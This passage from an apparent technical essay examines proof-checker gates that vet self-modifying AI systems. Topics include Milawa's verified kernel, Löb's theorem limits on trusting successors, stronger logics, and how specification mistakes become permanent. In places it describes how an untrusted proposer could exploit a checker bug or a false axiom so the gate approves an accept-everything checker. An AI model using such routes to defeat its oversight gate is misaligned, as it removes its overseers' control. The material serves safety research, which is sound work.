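- A program might accept only the right proofs and still do something harmful while it runs. Milawa's checkers can only compute an answer. The command for printing results isn't available in the logic, so a new checker can't print a false theorem itself and bypass the kernel.

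An AI system would also have to close both gaps. Under the split criterion, it must prove that the new checker doesn't operate a motor while reading a proof.

### The proof from outside

Given Milawa's own proofs, anyone who trusts the kernel can also trust Level 11. According to the ACL2 documentation page *Milawa*, Davis discusses the kernel informally in his dissertation and at some level assumes it is correct. Magnus Myreen and Davis later removed most of this assumption with a proof in HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's code follows the logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system they wrote to run Milawa, runs the code correctly. The proof covers all of Jitawa's roughly 8,200 machine instructions.

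Together, these results prove that Milawa, when it runs on Jitawa, either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems, whatever input it receives. That input can include any use of the switch command, so the theorem covers checkers that nobody has written yet as well as Davis's eleven. One outside proof about the rule for replacing checkers can therefore take the place of a separate outside proof about each new checker.

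The soundness of Milawa's logic matters when the checker is replaced. By then, the logic has proved the fidelity claim, but if that claim is false, the new checker might accept a false statement. The claim's truth follows from a HOL4 proof that everything Milawa's logic proves is true, a result that Milawa's logic could not have proved about itself.

Milawa's logic deals with recursive functions on whole numbers, symbols and pairs. It allows induction along an ordering that continues well past the whole numbers, up to a point logicians call ε₀. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, a shorter paper with the same title, Myreen and Davis point out that this logic is considerably weaker than higher-order logic, the logic of HOL4. HOL4 can therefore prove it sound directly. Kumar and colleagues had to assume that a suitable model exists when they used HOL4 to study higher-order logic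 itself, but Myreen and Davis did not. They still rely on HOL4, their description of the processor, the operating system and their own definition of truth for sentences in Milawa's logic.

The work revealed no soundness bugs, but it revealed two small mistakes. One was a missing entry in a table of functions. The other let the kernel accept definitions with badly formed lists of inputs. Both mistakes are in the printed dissertation, which many people had read carefully. Davis and Myreen don't see how anyone could have used them to prove a falsehood.

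### Whether a faster checker is worth having

Designers could also leave the old checker in place and let the proposers do more of the work. Harrison argued for something similar in theorem provers. A prover's suppliers can add new rules directly to its core, but Harrison warns that rules people consider "obviously sound" often turn out not to be. Proving a new rule correct inside the prover is safer but takes a great deal of effort. Harrison preferred to let users write any program they like, provided its final output consists of elementary steps.

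Much of the work in finding a proof is search, which can happen outside the checker. Harrison tested the approach on binary decision diagrams, a method for testing large logical formulas, because they seemed especially hard to reduce to elementary steps. The resulting version was about 40 times slower than an ordinary program. Harrison knew of no useful method that the approach made impossible, and of no proof that it must slow any method down by more than a constant factor.

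Milawa's table shows that an ordinary proof could not be completed at Level 1, which seems to be evidence against this. But Davis and Myreen acknowledge that checkers in the HOL family have two advantages over Milawa's first level. They can discard each step after using it, whereas Milawa has to keep the whole proof, and proofs in higher-order logic are likely to be much shorter. A chain that started with Candle would therefore need upgrades less than one that started with Milawa's Level 1. Still, a mathematician can tolerate a factor of 40 that may be too much for a system that must check a proof before every action.

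### What these upgrades leave as it was

Every new checker proves the same theorems from T, so it still accepts everything that follows from a false axiom. The specification doesn't change either. A faster checker for the drug pump will still accept 6 mg every 2 hours.

A faster checker can make an old mistake more dangerous. Suppose T has a false axiom, but the shortest proof that uses it to justify a harmful action is too long for the first checker to finish. The mistake does no damage at first, but a later checker that proves the same theorems may accept a shorter version of the proof.

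Whether replacing the old checker removes a bug in its code depends on how the designers write the equivalence condition. Milawa's fidelity claim refers to the Level 1 program, so if that program accepted a false proof, a new checker could accept the same falsehood and still meet the condition. If the condition refers instead to a separate statement of T's rules, a correct replacement would remove the bug. But the faulty checker has to approve its own replacement, so a proposer that found the bug first could prevent the repair by using the bug to "prove" the condition for a checker that accepts everything.

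The system also can't approve safe actions that T can't prove safe, such as starting the machine with the bell, no matter how many times it switches to a faster checker. To approve one, it would need a checker that accepts a sentence T doesn't prove, and the equivalence condition excludes every such checker.

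## Moving the checker to a stronger logic

To approve the machine with the bell, the system needs a checker for a theory that proves more than T. Some of the extra theorems may be false, so the system also needs a reason to trust the new theory.

### Safe actions that a fixed theory can't approve

Goodstein sequences, which the logician Reuben Goodstein described in 1944, give an example from ordinary arithmetic. It may seem less contrived than the bell, whose machine searches for contradictions in the gate's own theory. A sequence starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. That number is written in powers of 3 in the same way, every 3 is replaced with a 4, 1 is subtracted again, and so on. The sequence stops if it reaches 0.

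The sequence starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4, which is 2², begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for a very long time. It does reach 0, but the number of steps has about 121 million digits.

Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. The proof replaces the base with ω, an infinite number larger than every whole number:

- 4 = 2² becomes ω^ω.
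- 26 = 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2.
- 41 = 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1.

Changing the base leaves these infinite numbers as they are, and subtracting 1 always makes them smaller. Set theory proves that any descending sequence of them must end. Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence starting from 3, 4 or any other given number ends, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it can't prove that all such sequences end.

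Suppose a controller runs a heater until a Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and the specification requires only that the heater eventually switch off. A gate that uses Peano arithmetic can approve this controller for any particular starting number. It can't approve a version that lets the user enter any starting number, although that version is just as safe. The proposer could add a timer that switches the heater off after a day, which would make the controller easy to prove safe in Peano arithmetic. Many rejected actions probably have similar versions that the gate would accept, but those versions may be less useful.

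A checker that used a stronger theory would approve the controller but reject other safe actions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) shows that every gate that relies on a fixed, sound proof checker rejects some safe actions. The paper treats AI systems as programs. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. A program q improves on p if q scores 1 and p scores 0.

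We could write a program that goes through every possible text and lists each pair (p, q) for which the text is an acceptable proof of improvement. No program can list all the improvements, because p may score 0 by running forever, and there is no general way to detect that. So the gate misses some improvements. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, we could complete the list by adding them.

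The paper's main theorem is that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else, whether or not it uses proofs. To prove this, Moser and colleagues take a program p that scores 0 and construct a program q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q). Program q outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So q is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, and a gate that accepts only improvements must therefore reject q, even though q is an improvement.

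Several ways of relaxing the problem don't help. A search program that only has to find one improvement in a series of proposals still fails, because the source of the proposals can include a program like q. A gate that makes random choices can't keep its error rate below a third on every pair, because an ordinary program could then calculate the gate's chance of accepting each pair and choose the more likely answer. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to construct, but q still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person.

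The limits disappear if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and the gate handles only a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run every proposal and check the result. The program q is no longer a problem, because it would exceed the step limit by running the gate.

But a time limit introduces a different problem. Suppose there are six tasks, and each new version of a system does one more of them quickly but fails one more:

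| Version | Quick successes | Slow successes | Failures | Score within the time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every change because the measured score rises, even though the true score falls by half. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

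The mathematics is classical, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge, and they have checked the main theorems in Lean. The results show that whichever stronger logic a system moves to, it could still benefit from an even stronger one. They describe the worst case, though, so they don't show that the missed improvements would matter in practice.

### Why the old theory can't vouch for the new one

Write Con(T) for the sentence "T is consistent". The smallest natural step up from T is to T⁺, which is T with Con(T) as an extra axiom. If T is Peano arithmetic, T⁺ proves that the bell will stay silent. Anyone who trusts T already thinks that Con(T) is true, so the step looks safe. But T can't approve a checker for T⁺ under any of the tests so far:

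- The unified criterion requires T to prove that actions are safe whenever T⁺ proves they are. Since T⁺ proves everything that T does, T would have to vouch for its own proofs of safety, which Löb's theorem prevents.
- The equivalence condition requires T to prove everything that the new checker accepts. The new checker accepts Con(T), which T can't prove.
- The split criterion requires every later action to have a proof in T. An action that only T⁺ proves safe has no such proof.

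T can't even prove that T⁺ is consistent, because it would then prove its own consistency. But whenever T⁺ proves that an action is safe, T proves that if T is consistent, the action is safe, so the only assumption T lacks is Con(T).

A weaker test would require T to prove that if T is consistent, so is the new theory. Mathematicians often defend new axioms this way. Let T be Peano arithmetic, and let U again be Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, U is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Peano arithmetic can prove this itself, so U passes the test, even though U falsely proves that a heater will switch off.

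T⁺, the theory with the true axiom, fails the test that the theory with the false axiom passes. If Peano arithmetic could prove "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is T⁺", then T⁺ would prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent.

If U proves that a computer will never produce a certain output, then it never will. If the output did appear, Peano arithmetic could prove it by following the computation, and U would contain a contradiction. U makes mistakes about claims that something eventually happens, so a specification that only forbids events might seem safe.

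But a second upgrade removes this protection. U proves its own inconsistency, so every further theory passes the test, including a contradictory one whose checker accepts every action.

### Starting high and descending

Designers who expect to need ZFC later can start with ZFC instead of Peano arithmetic. They can also add soundness axioms for successive generations to use up. But each new checker can then verify fewer theorems than the last, which is a problem if later generations need to approve more kinds of action.

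Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a sequence of theories that descends forever without falling below a chosen level. The idea, in simplified form, starts with a ladder of theories. Level 0 is Peano arithmetic, and each higher level adds the soundness schema of the level below. Let k be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The theory of generation n contains two assumptions:

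- There is such a number k.
- Everything that level k − n of the ladder proves is true.

Generation n can prove that the next generation's theory is sound because that theory relies on level k − n − 1, one step below its own. If ZFC is consistent, no number codes a contradiction, so k does not exist and the countdown never reaches the bottom. Generation n can check that none of the first n numbers codes a contradiction, so it can always prove that k is larger than all of them.

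The drawback is that every agent in the sequence believes that set theory is inconsistent. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post about the problems left open after a MIRI workshop, calls this design Marcello's waterfall and notes that it leads to the procrastination paradox, in which every generation leaves the button for a later one to press. The post also mentions a modified version called the consistency waterfall, which avoids the paradox.

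The waterfall also requires constant change, because each agent can trust a successor with the next theory in the sequence but not an exact copy of itself. According to the post, such an agent would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code. Without that option, most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would prefer to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

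### Safety for an unknown number of steps

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets an agent trust a successor that uses exactly the same theory. The theory, P for short, adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ that stands for some whole number. None of the axioms gives its value. P also has a new axiom for each statement φ(κ):

if κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The agent may take an action only if P proves that the action is safe for the next κ steps. A parent can now approve a successor with the same gate and the same theory:

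1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the successor acts only on a proof in P that its action is safe for κ steps.
3. By the new axiom, the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
4. The parent uses one step, in which it does nothing but build the successor, so the whole plan is safe for κ steps.

Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because the parent loses a step each time it relies on the successor's proof. Under the new axiom, a sentence A that doesn't mention κ is true if P proves it and κ > 0. P can't prove that κ > 0.

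An outside observer can draw the stronger conclusion that, if Peano arithmetic is sound, an action that P proves safe for κ steps is safe for any number of steps. When κ is 0, the new axioms add nothing to Peano arithmetic, so everything P proves is true. If everything P proves is true for one value of κ, then the new axioms are true for the next value, and so is everything that follows from them. By induction, P's theorems are true whatever κ is.

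The machine with the bell also passes the check in P. If κ = 0, there is no time for the bell to ring. If κ > 0, the new axiom, applied to 0 = 1, shows that P contains no contradiction. Peano arithmetic is part of P, so it contains no contradiction either, and the bell does not ring.

A checker for P can even approve a replacement that adds Con(P) as an axiom, since Con(P) holds whenever κ > 0. But for the same reason, the new checker approves no actions that the old one would have rejected. The designers had already provided the extra strength by giving the first generation P instead of Peano arithmetic.

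This method works for specifications that can be divided into steps, but it helps much less with a goal like "the button will eventually be pressed". The successor's proof supports that sentence only if κ > 0, so the parent can't use the proof to justify waiting. The agent therefore avoids the procrastination paradox, but it trusts its successors about only some of its goals.

*Vingean Reflection* describes a case where this limit seems awkward. An agent faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. The agent could save time by choosing the same action, but it can't justify doing so because it trusts the copy about future decisions and not about the present one. A commenter thought the agent was right to refuse. If agents could rely on one another like this, each might assume that another had checked the action when none had. The post then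 specified that the copy had worked out the decision for itself.

### Large cardinals in place of κ

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of this method, which they call model polymorphism, in the proof assistant HOL4. They give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. A simple rule would accept any update that leaves the replacement mechanism and its checker unchanged and comes with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement. They wanted a rule that also allows updates to the checker.

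Fallenstein and Kumar start with a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size that we can't reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining a smaller number of smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that such a cardinal exists. If one does exist, it provides enough sets for a model of higher-order logic, and everything the logic proves is true in that model. They also wrote a program that takes a sentence and proves that the sentence means the same inside the model as outside. Together these results give "if higher-order logic proves A, then A" for any sentence A without type variables, which are symbols that can stand for any type.

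The proof of A can use only the ordinary axioms of higher-order logic, not the assumption about the cardinal. To trust proofs that assume n such cardinals, one inside another, we have to assume n + 1.

The system deals with this by counting updates. Write Large(t) for "there are t of these cardinals, one inside another", and Safe(t, v) for "version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". The system may install v only if it has a proof that, for every t,

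Large(t) → Safe(t, v).

Suppose the designers have verified everything in the first version except its replacement mechanism, and want to show that this version is safe for ten updates. They assume ten cardinals. Any version it installs comes with a proof that nine cardinals are enough for nine updates, and the designers can trust that proof because they assume ten. The new version can use the same argument about its own replacement, with nine cardinals and eight further updates.

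To cover every number of updates, the designers must assume that enough cardinals exist for each t. Fallenstein and Kumar derive this from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption that set theorists also use. Nobody can test such an assumption by experiment, so the reasons to believe it are set theorists' experience with it and its place in a wider theory.

Milawa requires a new checker to accept only what the old one could prove. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would instead require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. This rule could in principle allow a stronger logic, because the new checker could accept sentences that the old one couldn't prove, as long as the assumptions about cardinals were strong enough to show that those sentences are true. Fallenstein and Kumar left this for later work.

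MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the result in 2015, explains that the project was partly meant to show where the engineering difficulties lie. The most important difficulty, which was not apparent from the theory, came from type variables. If a sentence contains a variable for the collection of all sets in the model, the method requires that collection to be smaller than itself, which is impossible.

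### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, leaves the theory's proofs alone and changes what counts as permission to act. Write W(A) for "A is assertible", which means that there is a perfect rational justification for A. Weaver adds axioms about W to a theory such as Peano arithmetic, including these:

- A → W(A). Whatever is true is assertible.
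- W(A → B) → (W(A) → W(B)). Assertible sentences can be combined in the ordinary way.
- If W(A(n)) holds for every number n, then W("for every n, A(n)") holds.

He leaves out W(A) → A. That principle would imply that every justification is sound, including those that use the principle itself, and it would lead to a contradiction when combined with a sentence meaning "I am not assertible". He also doesn't assume that every sentence about W is either true or false.

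A further axiom states that all the main axioms are assertible. The enlarged theory can then prove, as a single sentence, that all its theorems are assertible, by showing that each line of any of its proofs is assertible. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theory can't infer A from W(A).

The agent follows what Weaver calls the box rule, under which W(A) permits any action that A would permit. The theory proves that the consistency of Peano arithmetic is assertible, and therefore that "the bell will stay silent" is assertible. The gate can now approve the machine without replacing its checker.

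The box rule also covers cases that a rule about provability alone would miss. An agent might prove "either A is true or the theory proves A" without being able to prove either half. A is assertible whichever half is true, so the agent may act.

Weaver shows that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that such a sentence is assertible. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. U is consistent, but if it is the original theory, the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence is then assertible too, so the box rule permits every action.

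The box rule lets an agent act on a theorem that an assistant has proved. Letting the assistant act for itself is harder, because the agent must then vouch in advance for all the assistant's judgements. Weaver first suggests allowing the assistant only to prove theorems. For a self-modifying system, this could mean restricting the parts of its code that it may rewrite, which comes close to a frozen gate.

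Weaver's other suggestion resembles parametric polymorphism. The first agent must prove that its action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, that is, with κ₁ Ws in front of it. The second agent must prove the same with κ₂ Ws, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and so on without end. All the agents use the same theory, and none of these numbers has a definite value. A sequence of ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so Weaver calls the solution nonstandard. He thinks the problem, as posed, probably has no standard solution.

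### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need to prove Con(T). It could assign Con(T) a probability of, say, 99.99% and approve the bell on that basis, though each new axiom would bring its own risk.

Demski asks instead when such an agent would leave its later selves unchanged, and says that an agent trusts its successor if it doesn't prefer to modify that successor. In the simplest result, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with an action for every observation it might make. Demski assumes that the agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it decides. Any policy that includes a self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without one, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. But the agent has already chosen all its future actions, so this result gives up the Vingean principle.

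A more realistic agent chooses each action when the time comes, so it may fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose the agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if the choices differ. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, and it may therefore want to change its own decision procedure. Demski first assumes that such cases don't occur, but finds the result unsatisfying because it depends mostly on that assumption.

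Demski's last theorem comes closest to what a chain of successors would need. In it, the agent knows that it will follow the same decision rule later, but not what it will do. The theorem assumes that each self-modification changes only one response, and that the agent can estimate the value of its best later choice without knowing what that choice is. Demski compares making this estimate to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admits that the assumption almost breaks the Vingean principle.

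These sketched results give conditions under which an agent would not want to change itself, but moving to a stronger logic requires knowing when a change is justified. Demski hopes to build on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or disproved them. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, so a gate that used them to judge new axioms would be unreliable at first.

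### What accepting a theory commits us to

Some philosophers think that anyone who accepts T already has all the justification they need to move to the next stronger theory. Brauer's *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* defends the thesis that believing a mathematical theory commits us to further sentences that don't follow from it, such as the statement that it is consistent. Brauer argues for the thesis using the idea of mathematical certainty.

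*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) derives a stronger commitment from two principles. Roughly, they are:

- Our commitments don't depend on how we choose the axioms. If a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that two sets of axioms have the same theorems, accepting either brings the same commitments.
- If every instance of a general statement is among our axioms, we are committed to the general statement.

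For each number p, T proves "if p codes a proof of A, then A". We can therefore add all these sentences to the axioms of T without changing its theorems. The second principle then commits us to the soundness schema, the general claim that if any number codes a proof of A, then A is true. The argument takes us from checking each action to trusting every proof in T, and anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the two principles.

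The main objection is that some people have principled reasons to accept a theory and nothing beyond it. A finitist, for instance, may accept a weak theory of arithmetic because it contains exactly the reasoning that doesn't presuppose an infinite totality. Others think Peano arithmetic marks the limit of what we can know from our understanding of the whole numbers alone. If the thesis is right, these positions are unstable, because accepting the theory already takes their holders past the limit they set. Brauer discusses the philosopher Walter Dean's version of this objection and replies that a careful statement of the thesis avoids the difficulties Dean raises.

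If the thesis is right, the designers have a reason to accept T⁺, but this doesn't change what T can prove, so the gate still can't approve the new checker. The designers could build in a rule that regularly adds the soundness schema of the system's current theory to that theory. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied sequences of theories that grow this way. If the first theory is sound, adding the schema keeps it sound.

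If the first theory contains a mistake, the rule can make the mistake much worse. A frozen checker for U would accept a proof that a heater will switch off when it won't, but it would never accept a false sum. Under the rule, the first upgrade adds "U is consistent" to U, which already proves the opposite. The new theory contains a contradiction, so its checker accepts every action.

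## Which specification mistakes become permanent

Moving to a stronger logic doesn't change the specification, so the drug pump's mistake survives that kind of upgrade too.

A mistake is locked in if no sequence of changes that the gate would approve can remove it. This depends on the gate's rules, not on how long the mistake lasts. A strictly frozen checker locks in every mistake in S, because no generation may change S. If the designers instead let the system replace S with a new specification, S′, after first proving in T that the change is acceptable, the system can remove some mistakes but not others.

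### Tightening and loosening

Take the split criterion, with S as the test for outward actions. A change to the system passes only if T proves that every later action will have a proof that it meets the old condition. After a switch to S′, the system will act on proofs of S′(c), so T needs a way to turn them into proofs of S(c). It has one if it can prove this comparison:

for every outward action c, S′(c) → S(c).

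In words, the old specification already permitted everything that the new one permits. For outward actions the argument is short:

1. After the change, if the system carries out c, then □S′(c).
2. T proves the comparison, so □(S′(c) → S(c)).
3. Provable sentences combine in the ordinary way, so □S(c).

No line infers S(c) from its own provability, so Löb's theorem doesn't block the argument.

The new gate will also apply to later changes to the system, so T has to cover those too. Write C for the old condition and C′ for the same condition with S′ in place of S. Let A be the sentence "every action that meets C′ also meets C". For outward actions, A is just the comparison. For an inward action, C′ requires every later action to have a proof that it meets C′, while C requires a proof that it meets C. If A is provable, any proof that an action meets C′ can be turned into a proof that it meets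 C, so the inward action meets C as well. T therefore proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A. Löb's theorem also keeps a parent from vouching for its successor's proofs, but here it helps the parent approve a stricter gate.

Suppose that S′ permits some action d, and that T proves S forbids it. The changed system might carry out d, so T would have to prove □S(d). But T proves ¬S(d), and therefore also □¬S(d). T would then prove its own inconsistency, which a sound theory cannot do. The change could pass only if T proved that the system would never carry out d, and then the permission would be useless.

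So the gate can approve a tighter specification but not a looser one. This means a system can repair a specification that permits too much, but not one that forbids too much. Wei's rule for accepting successor programs is one-way in the same sense.

Tightening is also easy to justify. A generation can add any requirement R, and the specification "S(c) and R(c)" will pass because it implies S(c). The system doesn't have to prove that R is sensible, or even that any action can meet it.

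Whether a mistake becomes permanent can therefore depend on whether it makes the specification too loose or too strict. Suppose the designers of the drug pump also want to limit the daily dose to 8 milligrams. If they write "grams" by mistake, the limit is a thousand times too high, but a later generation can lower it. If they write "micrograms" instead, the limit is a thousand times too low, and every later generation has to keep it.

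### An example with eight actions

In a system with only eight kinds of action, the specification S might permit actions 1 to 6 when the designers meant to permit 1 to 4 and 7.

| Action | Does S permit it? | Did the designers want it? | Mistake | Can the system repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Yes | Yes | None | |
| 5 and 6 | Yes | No | S permits too much | Yes |
| 7 | No | Yes | S forbids too much | No |
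| 8 | No | No | None | |

If a proposal permits only 1 to 4, it passes because S permits all four. T can prove this by checking each of the eight cases. A proposal to permit 1 to 7 fails because S forbids 7. A proposal to permit 1 to 4 and 7, which is exactly what the designers wanted, fails for the same reason, although it would correct all three errors. The system can drop 5 and 6 in a separate step, but no later step will add 7.

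Starting from S, the system can reach 64 specifications, one for each subset of the six permitted actions. The intended specification isn't among them, and the closest one permits actions 1 to 4. The 64 also include a specification that permits only action 5 and one that permits nothing. The gate also approves these, because it compares each new specification with the old one and has no record of what the designers wanted.

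How much the loss of action 7 matters depends on what the action is. Losing a slightly faster way to sort a list matters little. But if action 7 is closing a valve in an emergency, the gate will block it in every generation and the system will take its fallback action instead. Permanent mistakes can therefore reduce safety as well as usefulness, even when they are on the cautious side.

The mistakes about actions 5 and 6 may also be permanent, even though the system could correct them. A gate only accepts or rejects what a proposer offers, so 5 and 6 will stay until some proposer suggests dropping them. That proposer would have to work out that the designers didn't want them, and nothing in S indicates this. A proposer that has found a use for action 5 has a reason to keep it.

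If the designers required each generation to propose some tightening, a generation could meet that requirement by dropping action 4 instead of action 5, and the system could never get action 4 back.

### Barnacles

A successor can keep its parent's goal, G, and add requirements to it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call these "barnacles". If a successor acts only when it can prove that an action will reach G and also meet a further condition X, it still has a proof that each of its actions reaches G. A parent that tests only for G therefore has no reason to reject the successor.

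The choice of X can matter a great deal. The drug pump's specification, for example, allows both the correct dose, 2 and 6, and the dangerous one, 6 and 2.

- If X is "the first number is smaller than the second", only the correct dose remains. This barnacle repairs the specification.
- If X is "the first number is larger than the second", only the dangerous dose remains.
- If X is "both numbers are odd", no dose remains, and the patient gets no drug.

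All of these pass the parent's gate by the same one-line proof. A proposer can also add a barnacle without being hostile. For example, one generation might restrict the pump to even numbers because its hardware handles them faster, and the restriction could remain long after that hardware is gone.

Whether a later generation can remove an added condition X depends on which gate judges the change. Suppose each generation's own gate must approve the next generation. A successor whose gate requires both G and X can approve only changes that preserve both, so no later generation can drop X. If X protects the patient, it will protect every later patient too, but if X leaves only the dangerous dose, the chain can no longer correct a mistake that it could have corrected before X was added.

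The alternative is a gate frozen at the root, which compares every new specification with the original. Milawa similarly compares each new checker with Level 1. Later generations may then drop X, because G without X still meets the original test. Later specifications for the pump can drop the rule about odd numbers, but they can also drop the condition that excluded the dangerous dose. To deliver 6 mg every 2 hours, a proposer only has to propose returning to the original specification.

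In the example with eight actions, a chain of the first kind can permanently remove actions 5 and 6, whereas under a root gate one generation can stop using them and the next can start again. Neither arrangement ever permits action 7.

The two also differ in how small mistakes build up. Suppose, for illustration, that in each generation the system has a 1% chance of wrongly dropping any given one of the four good actions. If each generation's own gate judges the next, a good action has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of surviving 100 generations, so on average about one and a half of the four remain. After 500 generations, usually none remain. Under a root gate, a later generation can restore what an earlier one dropped, so these losses don't have to accumulate.

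Ideally, each generation would keep the added requirements that repair the specification and drop the bad ones. The designers could let each generation mark an added requirement as permanent or provisional, but the untrusted proposer would then choose the marks. The gate can't distinguish repairs from bad additions either, because the difference depends on what the designers meant, and the gate checks only against the specification they wrote.

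### False axioms about the world

Even if the specification is right, the gate can be wrong if T contains a false axiom about the world. In the example of the machine with the faulty register, T has an axiom that each register can hold any number up to 15, but the second register can't hold more than 5.

If T never incorporates any observations, the registers can keep ending up wrong indefinitely, even though the theory stays consistent and the proofs stay valid.

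The obvious remedy is to let the machine learn from its sensors. The gate wouldn't approve a sensor reading as a new axiom, because T can't prove in advance what a sensor will show, so the designers would have to build in a rule that adds readings automatically. Suppose they do, and after the machine writes a 6, the sensor reports that the register doesn't hold 6. T can now prove anything:

1. The register holds 6 (from the old axiom).
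2. The register holds 6, or 3 × 5 = 12 (from 1).
3. The register does not hold 6 (from the reading).
4. 3 × 5 = 12 (from 2 and 3).

The false axiom alone caused a wrong dose. Together with an accurate reading, it creates a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction proves any sentence, including "3 × 5 = 12". Even a checker with no bugs will then accept every action.

The system might first try to remove the false axiom from T, leaving a theory T′. Every proof in T′ is also a proof in T, so a checker for T′ meets the equivalence condition and the gate can approve it. Removing an axiom is another kind of tightening. The system can also replace the axiom with a weaker one that T already implies, such as "the second register can hold any number up to 5", which is true. But it can't add anything that T doesn't prove, such as its discovery that the register holds nothing higher than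 5, or an axiom about a new and better register if T implies nothing about it.

Even a correct repair of this kind can make things worse. With the weaker axiom, the pump can no longer prove that writing 2 and 6 will work, because the second register may not hold a 6, but it can still prove that 6 and 2 will work. The gate will therefore approve only 6 and 2, the dangerous dose. The false axiom had been hiding how much the specification's mistake mattered.

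The outcome also depends on whether the reading arrives before the system has weakened the axiom. If it does, T becomes contradictory and its gate accepts any change. By the definition of lock-in, the false axiom is then not locked in, since the gate would approve its removal. But the gate would approve every other change too, so what happens next depends on what the proposer submits.

Designers have several ways to avoid this:

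- They could reject any reading that contradicts T. But no program can tell in general whether a new sentence contradicts a theory like T, and a system that discards true readings keeps its false beliefs.
- They could use a paraconsistent logic, which doesn't allow everything to follow from a contradiction. None of the proof checkers described so far uses one, and such a logic would also reject some ordinary proofs.
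- They could make the axiom conditional: "if the register passed its latest test, it can hold any number up to 15 until the next test". A failed test then doesn't contradict the axiom but makes it inapplicable.

The conditional axiom seems the most practical, because engineers already think about parts this way. It can still be false if the register fails between tests, and the designers have to foresee the kinds of failure the test should detect.

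Some false axioms would survive any number of observations. The theory U, which has an axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, proves that a certain heater will eventually switch off. Finding the heater still running after a century wouldn't contradict this, because "eventually" sets no deadline. The system could drop the axiom at any time, but nothing it observes will ever give it a reason to.

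### Formal statements that missed their meaning

Nobody has yet tracked a specification mistake through successive generations of real AI systems vetted by an unchangeable proof checker, so there is no direct evidence that such mistakes become permanent. There is good evidence that people often write formal statements that don't match what they meant, and that automated provers find the mismatches. Much of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the checker is a real proof checker and the statement to be proved serves as the specification.

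The benchmark miniF2F contains 488 problems, many of them from mathematical competitions, in ordinary language and in formal versions for several proof assistants. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared the ordinary versions with the Lean ones, found differences in more than half of the problems and corrected more than 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written, in some cases because of a missing bracket. Another 169 were easier than intended, 81 of them much easier. Typically, the formal version left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption or restricted the result to non-negative numbers.

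Impossible statements are like specifications that forbid too much, and easy statements are like specifications that permit too much. In this collection, the easy statements outnumbered the impossible ones by about ten to one. They may also be harder to notice, since every prover fails on an impossible statement, but a proof of an easy one looks like a success.

Ospanov and colleagues measured how much the easy statements had raised the provers' scores. On the 45 problems in the test set whose original statements were much too easy, the best prover they tried, Goedel-V2, proved 42 of the original statements and 36 of the corrected ones. An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, fell from 21 to 10.

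They also combined provers with AI systems that translate problems into Lean, and compared the results with the original competition problems. With the best combination, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but only 49.2% had an accepted proof that also matched the original problem. More than a third of the accepted proofs earned no credit because, although Lean had checked them correctly, they proved statements that didn't match the original problems.

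Using another AI system to compare the formal statement with the original did not solve the problem. A language model judged about 97% of one system's translations faithful, while people who knew Lean judged about 66% faithful. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better judges. But a gate's designers would need very good evidence of that before letting a model confirm that S means what they intended.

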